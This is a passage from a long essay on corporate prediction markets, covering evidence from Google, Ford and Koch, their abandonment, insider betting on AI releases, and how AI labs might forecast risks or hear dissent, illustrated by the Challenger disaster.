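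Choosing *b* is awkward in practice. If it is too small, one careless trade moves the price too far, and if it is too large, traders get frustrated because they can hardly move the price. Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting, who ran markets at Microsoft, estimated how many people would trade and set *b* so that an answer's price would reach 99% if everyone staked everything on it (*Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, The Journal of Prediction Markets, 2009). In their example, 20 traders each have $10,000 of play money to bet on four possible levels of sales. This gives a *b* of about 463, and a single $5,000 bet moves an answer from 25% to about 33%. Berg and Proebsting admit that participation is hard to predict for a new market. They were trying out markets in which *b* grew as people put more money in.

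### Three companies compared with their experts

Bo Cowgill helped create Google's first prediction market as an employee and later became an economist. He and Zitzewitz analysed its records along with those of markets at Ford and at a large basic materials company. They called this company "Firm X" in the version published in 2015, but identified it as Koch Industries in the 2013 draft. The last row of the table shows the market's average squared error divided by that of the company's experts, so a value below 1 means the market was more accurate.

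| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Squared error relative to experts | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

The markets beat the experts at all three companies. Cutting the squared error by 25% cuts the typical error by only about 14%, but the forecasts were cheap. Google's prizes came to $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, Ford raffled a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch paid nothing and only publicised the best traders.

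Ford's experts were the hardest to beat. They had spent years forecasting weekly sales of six vehicle lines, which the company needs for planning production. Most traders could not have copied them, because Ford keeps its official sales forecasts secret. But there were only 78 forecasts to compare, and a gap in accuracy as large as the one between the market and the experts would arise by luck about one time in ten. The best statistical combination of the two gave a weight of 0.67 to the market and 0.38 to the experts, so the experts knew things that the traders didn't.

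The Google and Koch results are statistically stronger, but the markets were compared with weaker forecasts. Those companies had no official forecasts for these questions, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz inferred them from the ranges that an expert, such as the product manager for Gmail, chose when setting up the market. A manager dividing the possible answers into five equally likely ranges may not try as hard as someone whose job is forecasting.

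### Optimism at Google

The main fault in Google's prices was optimism. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company by an average of 10 percentage points. The bias was largest, at about 24 points, in markets on whether projects would finish on schedule. It wasn't statistically significant in markets on demand for Google's products, and prices in markets on outside news were too pessimistic. A lab should therefore trust a market's price less on whether its safeguards will be ready by launch than on what an outside tester will find.

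Members of the project team and their friends were more likely than others to bet on the good outcome. They may have wanted to impress management or believed the outcome was likely. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found evidence for both explanations, and also for inexperience. New employees were more optimistic than their colleagues, and most had come straight from university. Google advised its teams to set targets that they would meet about 65% of the time, and a newcomer might have mistaken a target for a forecast.

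When Google's shares rose 2%, prices for good outcomes in its internal market were 3 to 4 points higher than usual the next day. The effect was gone a day later, whereas it would have lasted if the shares had risen on real news about Google's projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the effect to mood. Having more employees trade doesn't cancel out this bias the way it does individual mistakes, because the whole company shares the mood.

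The biases in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets had largely disappeared by the end of the period. At both companies, experienced traders made money by betting against the biases, and people who had done badly were more likely to stop trading. Past success predicted future success at all three companies, so a market also produces a rough track record for each trader. Successful forecasters gain influence because they have more tokens to bet, without anyone having to decide who they are.

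Koch's prices showed almost no bias from the start. Of the 58 people invited, 57 took part, and they made an average of 220 trades each. But 96% of Koch's questions concerned outside events, such as the unemployment rate or the price of spandex in China. Employees had no career reason to make these outcomes look good, so Koch's results are weak evidence that hand-picked staff would be unbiased about their own projects.

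The least accurate prices came from a two-week market at Ford on which new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would appeal to focus groups. Every contract opened at 50%. Contracts on features with lukewarm support among employees stayed far too high even after dozens of trades, and almost none of those features appealed to the focus groups. A lab that opened markets on unfamiliar questions and acted on the prices two weeks later could be relying on similarly inflated forecasts.

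A market can show executives what employees believe but won't tell them directly. For six quarters in a row, Google failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. A senior manager joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed its plans for the team and its criteria for candidates, and made the hire that quarter.

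### People who sit together trade alike

Google's records showed where each trader sat, to within a few feet. Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office made the most similar bets. On the same floor, bets were less similar the farther apart people sat. Bets by people on different floors of one building were no more alike than bets by people in different cities.

Google employees who sat near each other made similar bets, and not just because like-minded people chose to sit together. Google moved its American staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether people's bets changed when their neighbours did. Bets were also more alike among people who worked together, belonged to the same email lists or shared a native language other than English. Most other demographic similarities made no difference.

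A lab should therefore not assume that it has as many independent opinions as traders. If 30 traders sit in six rooms and everyone in a room thinks the same, it has only six. For a question about biological weapons, everyone who has seen the test results may sit in one room, so the lab may have only one informed opinion.

The traders weren't typical employees either. Fewer than a quarter of the people with accounts ever traded, and those who did were more likely to be programmers and to belong to email lists about investing or poker. Similarly, engineers who enjoy betting might trade in a lab's market while a biologist who knows the answer does not.

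### Hewlett-Packard, Siemens and Microsoft

There is less evidence from other companies. Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran markets at Hewlett-Packard to forecast sales. According to Hanson, the markets beat the official forecast six times out of eight. That is encouraging, but markets no better than the official forecast would do at least that well by chance about 14% of the time.

The best-known stories are about late projects. Gerhard Ortner ran markets on project deadlines at Siemens in the 1990s. By the usual account, traders expected a software project to be late while the company's planning tools still showed it on schedule. At Microsoft, Proebsting reportedly opened a market on when a product would ship, and the price of an on-time release collapsed almost at once.

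Both companies ran markets on project completion, but these stories are anecdotes about single projects, and nobody retells the ones where a market wrongly predicted a delay. Predicting trouble is also fairly safe. In Google's markets with two possible answers, traders priced the good outcome at 46% on average, and it happened only about 20% of the time. An employee who always predicted the bad outcome would have been right about 80% of the time. To learn whether a market adds anything, a company has to compare its forecasts with that employee's, and neither story includes such a comparison.

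Claims by companies that sell prediction markets deserve similar caution. *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010) reports a claim by the vendor Crowdcast that a video game company's staff forecast review scores 32% more accurately than its marketing department. It also reports that more senior staff forecast less accurately. That would be an important finding for a lab whose executives judge AI capabilities, but the article doesn't name the client or give a sample size.

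### Markets inside AI labs

At least two companies that build leading AI models, Google and Anthropic, have internal prediction markets. Their employees can bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project, according to a December 2025 report by The Information that Kubinec cites in *Prediction markets*.

More is known about Google's prediction markets. Dan Schwarz, who now runs FutureSearch, created the current one in 2020. He writes in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that he filled it with entertaining questions to attract users, as the founders of Google's first market had. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the current market is called Gleangen and that any employee can write a question, though most people are bad at it. Much of the content is secret because it concerns Google's plans.

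Outsiders don't know who at Anthropic can see the prices, how many people trade or how accurate the market has been. There is also no public sign that employees of Anthropic or Google have traded a question about a dangerous capability, a safeguard or a release decision, though they may well have. Gleangen's open rules would make it easy for someone at Google to post such a question, but Google DeepMind would learn very little from a joke market with four traders. Meta's employees are also testing a play-money prediction app, according to TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026), but Meta is developing it as a product and apparently not using it to forecast its own work.

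Lab employees have information worth trading on. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on Polymarket, a public betting site, bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, The Information reported. Nobody has shown that those traders worked at OpenAI, but the company fired an employee for using confidential information on outside prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

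An internal market turns this into an advantage, because the company wants its best-informed people to trade. But the market's prices can become a new secret to protect. Google showed prices from its first market on the home page of its internal website. If a lab did the same with a question on whether its next model will reach a Critical threshold, every employee would learn roughly what the testers think and could use that to bet on Polymarket. Google left out the questions most directly tied to its share price, such as advertising revenue, and others that were too confidential for the whole company to see. Its market still covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. A lab would probably leave out its most important safety questions, or open them to only a few people.

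### Few traders and interested traders

Hanson designed his market maker with small groups in mind. It works like an ordinary scoring rule with a single trader and like a market with many (Hanson 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*). People can always trade with the market maker, but they may choose not to. At Microsoft, activity jumped when a market opened or the organisers sent a reminder, then died down until the next reminder.

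When few people trade, the opening price and the traders' budgets matter a lot. If *b* is 100 and a trader has 20 tokens, she can move the price from 50% only to 59%, even if she is sure of the answer. With a *b* of 20 she could move it to 82%, but a colleague who had misread the question could move it just as far. It is also hard to keep traders anonymous in a small market. When five people have access to a model and the price jumps an hour after a test finishes, their manager can probably work out who traded.

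Schwarz looked at public markets on Polymarket and Kalshi that he thought could be useful to someone. Among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no significant relationship among shorter markets. Some thinly traded markets were very inaccurate. Kalshi's markets on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 in trades, and one gave a 3% chance of a surge in German cases a week before the Omicron variant arrived and caused one.

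Someone may also trade to move the price rather than to profit. Suppose the true chance that a model is dangerous is 30%, the price is 30%, and a manager who wants to launch pushes it down to a reassuring 5%. With *b* at 100, he must stake 179 tokens and should expect to lose about 32 of them. If traders start with 1,000 tokens and the prizes are worth $50 per person, that expected loss is worth about $1.60.

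The usual reply is that the manager has also given anyone who knows better a chance to gain 32 tokens by trading against him. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that in past cases of apparent manipulation in public markets, other traders moved in and reduced the effect. One laboratory experiment found that manipulators didn't make prices less accurate, while another found that their effect on accuracy depended on how traders' information overlapped. But a correction requires someone who knows the truth, has tokens and is willing to contradict the manager. At Google, many knowledgeable programmers who weren't on the project in question pushed prices back towards the truth. In a restricted market on an unreleased model, everyone who has seen the evidence might want the model to launch.

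Traders can also change the outcome they bet on. Koleman Strumpf, who edited the special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets, points out that employees can sabotage a project much more easily than they can rescue it. Few people would delay a safeguard to win play money, but the risk of sabotage is a good reason not to offer large prizes.

### Distant dates and catastrophes

All this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly. Google gave traders new tokens every quarter and wrote questions that would resolve by the quarter's end. Ford's sales markets resolved weekly, and most of Koch's markets resolved monthly.

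Questions that resolve years from now tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens within five years, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A trader who is confident that the chance is 90% should pay no more than about $0.71 for a "yes" contract and $0.08 for a "no". She will therefore not trade while a "yes" contract costs between $0.71 and $0.92, although she thinks nearly all of those prices are wrong. Play money earns no interest, but traders still prefer to spend it on questions that will pay out before they leave the company.

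In December 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold put the odds of artificial general intelligence arriving before 2036 at about even, according to The Information. It could be a decade before anyone can score that forecast. To avoid such delays, GE and Motorola have settled some contracts based on the market's own later price. Traders then only have to predict what their colleagues will think, not the event itself, so a price can persist just because everyone expects everyone else to believe it.

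Prediction markets are worse at forecasting catastrophes. A bet on a disaster that destroys the company or the world never pays out, just like a bonus for forecasting the company's bankruptcy, so the price falls towards zero however likely people think the disaster is.

Even for disasters that people would survive, markets are bad at distinguishing small probabilities. Suppose the price is 1% and a trader is convinced it should be 0.1%. With *b* at 100, she must stake 230 tokens to correct the price, and will win 0.9 tokens if the disaster doesn't happen. She expects to gain about 0.7 tokens, compared with 8.2 for moving a price from 50% to 70%. Most people wouldn't bother, and the price would stay ten times too high. The company could choose a formula that makes trading easier near 1%, but trading would then be harder at some other price, because *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market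 Makers* (2012) proves that no market maker with the same maximum loss can make trading easier at every price.

### Markets compared with weighted averages

Instead of running a market, a lab could ask each employee for a probability and average the answers, giving more weight to people with good track records. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a Good Judgment Project experiment that compared the two methods by randomly assigning more than 2,400 forecasters either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Over 261 questions, the market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities but less accurate than the project's weighted average of team members' forecasts. The weighted average had its biggest advantage early in long-running questions, which is when a lab most needs a warning.

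That market had no automated market maker, so one with Hanson's design might have done better. Results from public betting sites don't settle whether markets are more accurate than other forecasting methods. Schwarz wanted to compare these sites with play-money sites and with Metaculus, which has no trading, but found too few questions in common. His company sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the answer, but he is right that the operators of the big markets haven't shown that theirs are more accurate.

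An average works better for a capability call, I mean for the kind of question that perhaps ten people at a lab can answer. 

Asking each person for a forecast uses everyone's opinion, including that of a biologist who dislikes betting, and preserves disagreement. If nine analysts say 5% and one says 60%, a lab needs to know that and ask the tenth why, but a market price of 10% would hide the disagreement.

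Stated probabilities also make fairer track records than market profits, which reward speed as well as judgement. Suppose a market opens at 50% on something that obviously won't happen. With *b* at 100, the first trader to move the price to 5% earns 64 tokens. A colleague who then spends a day reading test logs and moves it to 3% earns two. A company can reduce this problem by choosing sensible opening prices, as Ford and Koch mostly did.

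Markets make more sense for questions that many employees each know a little about, such as whether a new monitoring system will be ready by March. The lab doesn't have to guess who knows, and the price moves as soon as someone learns something. The lab could also ask traders for private probabilities before the market opens. Comparing these with later prices would show whether trading had made the forecasts more accurate, within a few months of ordinary questions.

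## Why companies abandon internal forecasting

Internal prediction markets outperformed experts or official forecasts at several companies, yet most companies that tried them gave them up. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) lists more than two dozen large organisations that have used one, including Boeing and Yandex. Most ran a trial and never made the market part of their business. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when the company stopped collaborating with academics at Caltech, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates left.

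Yagudin and his co-authors, all experienced forecasters, wrote the report for Upstart, a lending company that was considering starting its own prediction market. They advised against it, except for limited uses and questions about the wider economy. They were much more confident that companies drop these markets than about the reasons.

### Google's two markets

Google's first market, Prophit, opened in 2005. Employees bet a play currency called Goobles on questions such as how many people would use Gmail and whether Google would open an office in Russia. The organisers mixed in "fun markets" on films, petrol prices and sport, according to The Dartmouth's *Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data* (2008).

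Some of Prophit's forecasts influenced managers. Google finally filled a vacant executive position after traders bet heavily that it would fail to do so again. ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* describes another manager who looked into a project after seeing that traders expected a delay, and found glitches. But Astral Codex Ten reports that when the market's founders left, nobody really knew what to do with it, and Google abandoned it in 2011.

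Dan Schwarz started Google's second internal prediction market, Gleangen, in 2020, and described both markets in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. In Gleangen's first year or so, more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions. Moderators fixed badly written questions, and some of the best traders won prizes such as iPads.

Google's Gleangen had plenty of forecasters, but few people with power read their forecasts. The employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives took much notice of it. Its most popular use was predicting when staff would have to return to the office. In August 2024, the team was still trying to make it useful to senior management.

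Schwarz thinks he asked the wrong questions. Gleangen's traders forecast whether Google would add language models to Gmail by spring 2023, but executives wanted to know whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. In a passage he quotes on Hacker News, a technology forum, he writes that acting on forecasts of a company's own progress means understanding "the moral mazes that managers face". Forecasts of competitors' progress have almost none of these problems.

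### Managers who dislike the odds

Robin Hanson thinks companies reject prediction markets because the markets are politically disruptive. He gives the example of a manager who volunteers to run a hiring committee. Officially she wants the best candidate for the company, but she really wants someone decent who will also side with her faction. If a market predicted which candidate would perform best, her motive would be harder to hide.

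Markets can also show that managers are worse at predicting than they seem. Mat Fogarty, chief executive of market vendor Crowdcast, told Taylor that many clients wanted to stay anonymous because the results "may undermine the credibility of their awesome management". A manager can persuade an analyst to drop a pessimistic private estimate more easily than she can dismiss a market price that her own boss can see.

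Blaming office politics flatters the people who design and sell markets, since it implies that their product failed because it revealed too much of the truth. Michael Story, who wrote *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, suspects that the forecasting community is being self-serving when it gives this explanation. Leaders who are keen to start a market often ask him for advice, and he nearly always tells them not to.

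Metaculus's forecasts about global risks, health and technology don't embarrass any particular manager, yet institutions evidently ignore them too. Schwarz, who used to work there, writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Hanson's explanation therefore can't be complete, though it may still explain why companies ignore forecasts about their own projects.

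### Questions that leaders don't need answered

Story's main objection is that the questions best suited to a market are rarely the ones leaders care about. A market also misses any danger that nobody has thought to ask about.

Suppose an executive at a lab wants to know whether a model's safeguards against cyberattacks are good enough. The question writer instead asks whether an outside team will get a working attack out of the model within two weeks. The writer must also decide whether an attack on outdated software counts and whether the team must be able to repeat it. Each rule makes the question easier to settle but may take it further from what the executive wanted to know.

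Even professional forecasting organisations find it difficult to write good questions. Schwarz told Clara Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that most bad questions are too trivial, so every good forecaster reaches the same answer after half an hour of research. On a good question, forecasters keep changing their minds as they learn more. According to the Institute for the Future (IFTF), Adam Siegel of Inkling, another market vendor, said that markets fail mainly because the questions are badly built, people don't understand the concept, or the software is too hard to use.

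### Whether the forecasts are worth their cost

An accurate forecast is worth nothing to a company if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a manager can spend $300,000 on extra engineers to prevent a delay that would cost $1 million. She should do it if the chance of a delay is above 30%. She already thinks it is 50%, so a market price of 70% would make no difference. A price of 10% would, because she could save the $300,000 and accept an expected loss of $100,000. If there is one chance in ten that the price will turn out that low, and otherwise it will stay above 30%, the market is worth

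0.1 × ($300,000 − $100,000) = $20,000

Yagudin and colleagues give the example of 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, who each spend one to four hours on a market. Their time costs the company between $1,000 and $40,000, so the market might or might not pay for itself. At Google, prizes came to only $10,000 a quarter, but Yagudin and colleagues roughly estimate that the traders' time cost $1.5 million, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million. Story puts the cost of a forecasting project at six figures or more, including software, prizes, a project leader and question writing.

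Release decisions at an AI lab can involve far more money. If the sums in the example were 100 times larger, the market would be worth $2 million, and the traders' time would be a minor expense. Cost is therefore a good reason not to run markets on routine matters, but it hardly justifies neglecting forecasts of a model's most dangerous capabilities.

A company may also fail to notice that a market is helping. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that executives might not perceive a 20% improvement in their decisions and would drop the market after the trial. Suppose managers made the right decision 60% of the time before the market and 72% with it. They would need to compare about 123 decisions from each period to be reasonably sure the improvement wasn't luck. At ten major decisions a year, each period would have to last about 12 years.

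The difficulty of proving that internal forecasting markets are useful helps explain why they shut down when their champions leave. A market's founder believes in the method and keeps it going without proof, but her successor sees a definite cost and a benefit that nobody can demonstrate.

### Too few forecasters, and a lesson from the spies

Most people don't like forecasting, according to Story, and the public forecasting sites largely share the same users. He thinks a company with 100,000 employees can make forecasting work because it needs only the 100 or so who are most interested. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would have five forecasters. Participation was much higher at Google, where roughly one in 15 of the parent company's about 150,000 employees took part in Gleangen's first year. But even at that rate, a team of 20 safety testers would have only one or two forecasters.

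A lack of people is a less convincing explanation for governments. Schwarz writes that the CIA, the wider US intelligence community and British government intelligence analysts have all run small trials of internal prediction markets, with mixed success. American agencies had an Intelligence Community Prediction Market and paid for the tournaments that the Good Judgment Project won, so they had unusually good evidence that forecasting methods can work.

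Story cites a paper on why big intelligence organisations still didn't adopt these systems. The paper attributes this to bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of how accurate the platforms can be. The second reason seems the most worrying for a lab. A lab can overrule bureaucrats and teach people how accurate the platforms are, but better forecasts won't help an executive who wants a yes or no instead of a probability.

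Habit is another reason companies abandon internal forecasting. *A hard look at prediction markets* (2008), a post on the intelligence-studies blog Kent's Imperative, observes that analysts under pressure almost always fall back on familiar methods, while prediction markets require a lot of work up front "for highly uncertain results". A lab's staff are under similar pressure in the days before a release, when a forecast of the model's risks would be most useful.

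### Forecasts that undo themselves

Traders bet that Google would fail to hire an executive. Their forecast was useful because it prompted management to make the hire, but the traders lost their bets as a result. One commenter on Hacker News predicted that traders would learn to avoid questions whose outcome executives could change, leaving those markets with fewer well-informed traders.

Sometimes no market price can be accurate, because managers act on the price and change the outcome. Suppose a safeguard has an 80% chance of being late if managers do nothing and a 20% chance if they send extra engineers, which they do whenever the market price is above 50%. If the price is 80%, managers send the engineers and the true chance falls to 20%. If traders foresee this and push the price down to 20%, managers do nothing and the true chance returns to 80%. The price may end up around 50%, with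 nobody sure whether managers will send engineers, and managers would then learn little about how much trouble the project was in.

A forecaster's track record can suffer when managers act on her warning. Suppose an analyst gives a project an 80% chance of finishing late, and managers then rescue it so that it finishes on time. She gets a Brier score of 0.64, where lower is better. A colleague who said 20% and persuaded nobody to act gets 0.04. A lab that rewards accuracy would therefore discourage useful warnings.

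The lab can avoid much of this by asking how likely the safeguard is to be late if nobody intervenes, and how likely if the lab adds engineers. It then scores only the forecast for the option it chooses. The analyst can answer 80% to the first question and 20% to the second without contradicting herself. The problem rarely arises with outside events, since a lab's forecast of a rival's launch date, for example, is unlikely to affect that date.

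### Betting against your own project

An employee who has bet on a delay can also cause one. Another Hacker News commenter worried about people "studiously slowing down the process" to win. An earlier comment had said that any bet gives people a reason to change the outcome, and Schwarz replied that researchers who have studied corporate markets don't find evidence of manipulation. That is mildly reassuring, though it is hard to tell an engineer who is working slowly on purpose from one who is stuck.

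The small stakes of internal markets are a better protection. Suppose an engineer buys 100 contracts for 0.20 tokens each, and each contract pays one token if a safeguard is late. If it is late, she gains 80 tokens. At $50 in prizes per 1,000 tokens, that is worth $4, and few people would risk their jobs for that amount.

People can win much more on public betting sites. A safety tester who spends $5,000 on contracts at 20 cents, betting that her lab will miss a release date, makes $20,000 if it does. She may be able to cause the delay by asking for another week of tests. Her colleagues would have trouble telling whether she wanted the extra week for safety or for profit, and managers who wanted to launch could accuse an honest tester of placing such a bet. This gives labs a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to forbid their staff to bet on releases.

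### Gambling and securities law

Prophit's creators wanted to offer it to the public, but American gambling law was an obstacle. The law is a smaller obstacle inside a company that hands out free tokens, because employees can win a prize but can't lose their own money. So gambling law better explains why Google never released Prophit to the public than why the company stopped using it. Yagudin and colleagues add that a cautious company may still not want to depend on a method that lawmakers could later ban.

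Securities law is harder to avoid. American law restricts people who know important secrets about a company from trading its shares. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, explained the problem in an interview quoted by Astral Codex Ten. If a few executives open a market on whether an acquisition they are discussing will go through, everyone who sees the price becomes an insider. A company therefore needs questions that matter to it but "do not reveal financially critical information", and Varian said these weren't easy to find. Bo Cowgill made a similar point at a conference on prediction markets, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

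AI labs now have the same problem. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know the chance that its next model will be delayed or cross a capability threshold. Anthropic could show the prediction market's price to only a few people, but then it might as well ask them for their probabilities.

### Bets on AI releases

Some people with inside knowledge of AI labs appear to have already bet on public sites. The Polymarket accounts that made over $13,000 betting on the release date of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 were part of a larger pattern. The data company Unusual Whales examined bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts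 bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new account bet that he would return. It made over $16,000 and never bet again.

None of this proves that employees placed the bets. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as new accounts and large stakes, but an outsider who had heard a rumour could also open an account and bet heavily. Someone who searches three years of bets for suspicious winners will find some who were just lucky. OpenAI hasn't named the employee it fired over prediction markets or said what they bet on, so the public can't tell whether any of these bets were that person's.

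Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (March 2026) reported that few of the more than 100 firms it had contacted had explicit rules on the subject. Google had no comment. But OpenAI, which forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, had recently updated its rules to cover prediction markets explicitly.

Two months later, prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made $1.2 million on Polymarket by betting on which people and topics would top Google's list of 2025 searches. When he bet on the singer who came first, other traders gave that result almost no chance. Google put him on leave and called betting with confidential information "a serious breach of our policies," according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to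 make $1M* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

The case matters for how a lab should run an internal market, even though it doesn't involve an AI release. Google said the engineer found the information using a tool available to all employees. An internal market on release dates would be another such tool, and its most valuable prices would be those furthest from Polymarket's.

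Ordinary share-trading rules don't cover this. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to limit when staff could sell their shares, but that such limits don't apply to prediction markets. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* (2026), a law firm's briefing, quotes a US attorney calling fraud in these markets "plainly criminal". The Securities and Exchange Commission has suggested that it may also claim authority over contracts on events at particular companies. A lab's lawyers now have more reason to worry about anything that looks like staff betting on the company's secrets.

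### Which obstacles are worse at an AI lab

Secrecy and having too few informed forecasters are the most serious obstacles. A lab that excluded questions about unreleased models from its market would lose the questions that matter most for safety, and only a few people have the evidence to answer them.

Companies also worry about lawsuits. If a model causes serious harm, the victims' lawyers can demand internal records. If staff had put the chance that a safeguard would fail at 15% and the lab released the model anyway, that number would be easier to use in court than a memo full of qualifications. Investors' lawyers could also compare prices in an internal prediction market with the company's public statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research, while the private version said that it might have. If an internal market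 had put the chance of that doubling at 45%, the difference between the public statement and the company's private view would have been obvious.

A lab's lawyers may prefer vague language to numerical estimates, which a court could use against the lab. But vague language is bad for the lab's decisions, and it may not protect the lab, because a court can also read an employee's message that a model seems dangerous. A record of low estimates, made in good faith before a release, could help the lab show that it had taken care. Whether recorded estimates help or hurt the lab in court probably depends on whether it acted on the high ones.

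Other obstacles should be milder. AI researchers are used to probabilities, and many of them train language models with a version of the logarithmic score, so they would need little explanation of the concept that Siegel found people didn't understand. Labs also regularly produce measurable results, such as benchmark scores and the number of security incidents. AI systems can draft questions, look for loopholes in the wording and make forecasts for a few dollars, which removes much of the cost that Story and Yagudin complained about.

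Having plenty of measurable results doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Schwarz told Collier that questions about AI are among the hardest to forecast, and that the best forecasters do little better on them than chance. A benchmark score may also be easy to measure but of little use to an executive deciding whether to release a model.

A lab could start by following Schwarz's advice and asking about its competitors. For example, staff could forecast whether a rival will release a model before June that solves a given set of hacking challenges. The answer would matter to any decision that rests on marginal risk, and an outside team could settle the question once the model was public. The question wouldn't embarrass the lab's managers or expose its secrets. But it wouldn't use what employees know about their own unreleased models, which is the main reason to ask them.

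## Dissent channels and protection for staff who disagree

Employees who know something worrying about an unreleased model can't put it into a forecast unless somebody asks them the right question. A dissent channel, a formal route for disagreement that bypasses an employee's manager, lets them raise the concern themselves. Their warning can also change the lab's decision before the outcome is known, whereas the lab can't score a forecast until afterward.

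### Broken rules and different estimates

Suppose a lab's safety policy requires tests before staff use a new model internally, and a team skips them. Anyone who notices can report a broken rule, and an investigator can find out what happened. Now suppose the team ran every test, but an analyst puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 30% and her boss puts it at 5%. Nobody has broken a rule, so an investigator would find nothing wrong. The analyst needs somewhere to record her estimate and reasons, and someone above her boss who will read them.

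Most whistleblowing policies and laws deal with broken rules. If a lab has no other kind of channel, an analyst whose forecast differs from her boss's by 25 percentage points must either keep quiet or accuse her boss of misconduct. Most people would rather keep quiet than turn a disagreement about a forecast into a fight about somebody's honesty.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The forecast was unusually cold for Florida, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. Thiokol at first backed them and advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

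NASA's booster managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided, without giving the engineers a vote, to recommend a launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

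The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the officials who gave the final approval didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. The engineers' objection had reached only the NASA managers who disagreed with it, and they didn't pass it on.

The engineers had also undersold their evidence. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which had happened in warm weather as well as cold. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had shown damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

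(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.3%

When someone asked Boisjoly that night to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, later used the flight records to estimate at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. That estimate would have been harder to dismiss than an unquantified worry about the cold. But a lab should still listen to warnings that come without a number, because the person who spots a danger may not be the best person to estimate it.

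The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down, on slips of paper, the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two of the engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's to about 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, said 1 in 100,000. Discovering this disagreement took only a few minutes, but Feynman did it after the Challenger accident.

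Track records would not have settled the argument in time. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. By the engineers' estimate, the chance of that was 79%, and by the managers' estimate it was almost certain, so the managers would have had slightly better scores. The loss on the 25th flight would have put the engineers ahead, because they had considered a loss 1,000 times more likely.

Even those who turned out to be right suffered for speaking up. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation. Thiokol moved him out of his job after he told the commission about the engineers' objections, and reinstated him only when members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts.

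### Why groups overlook what only one member knows

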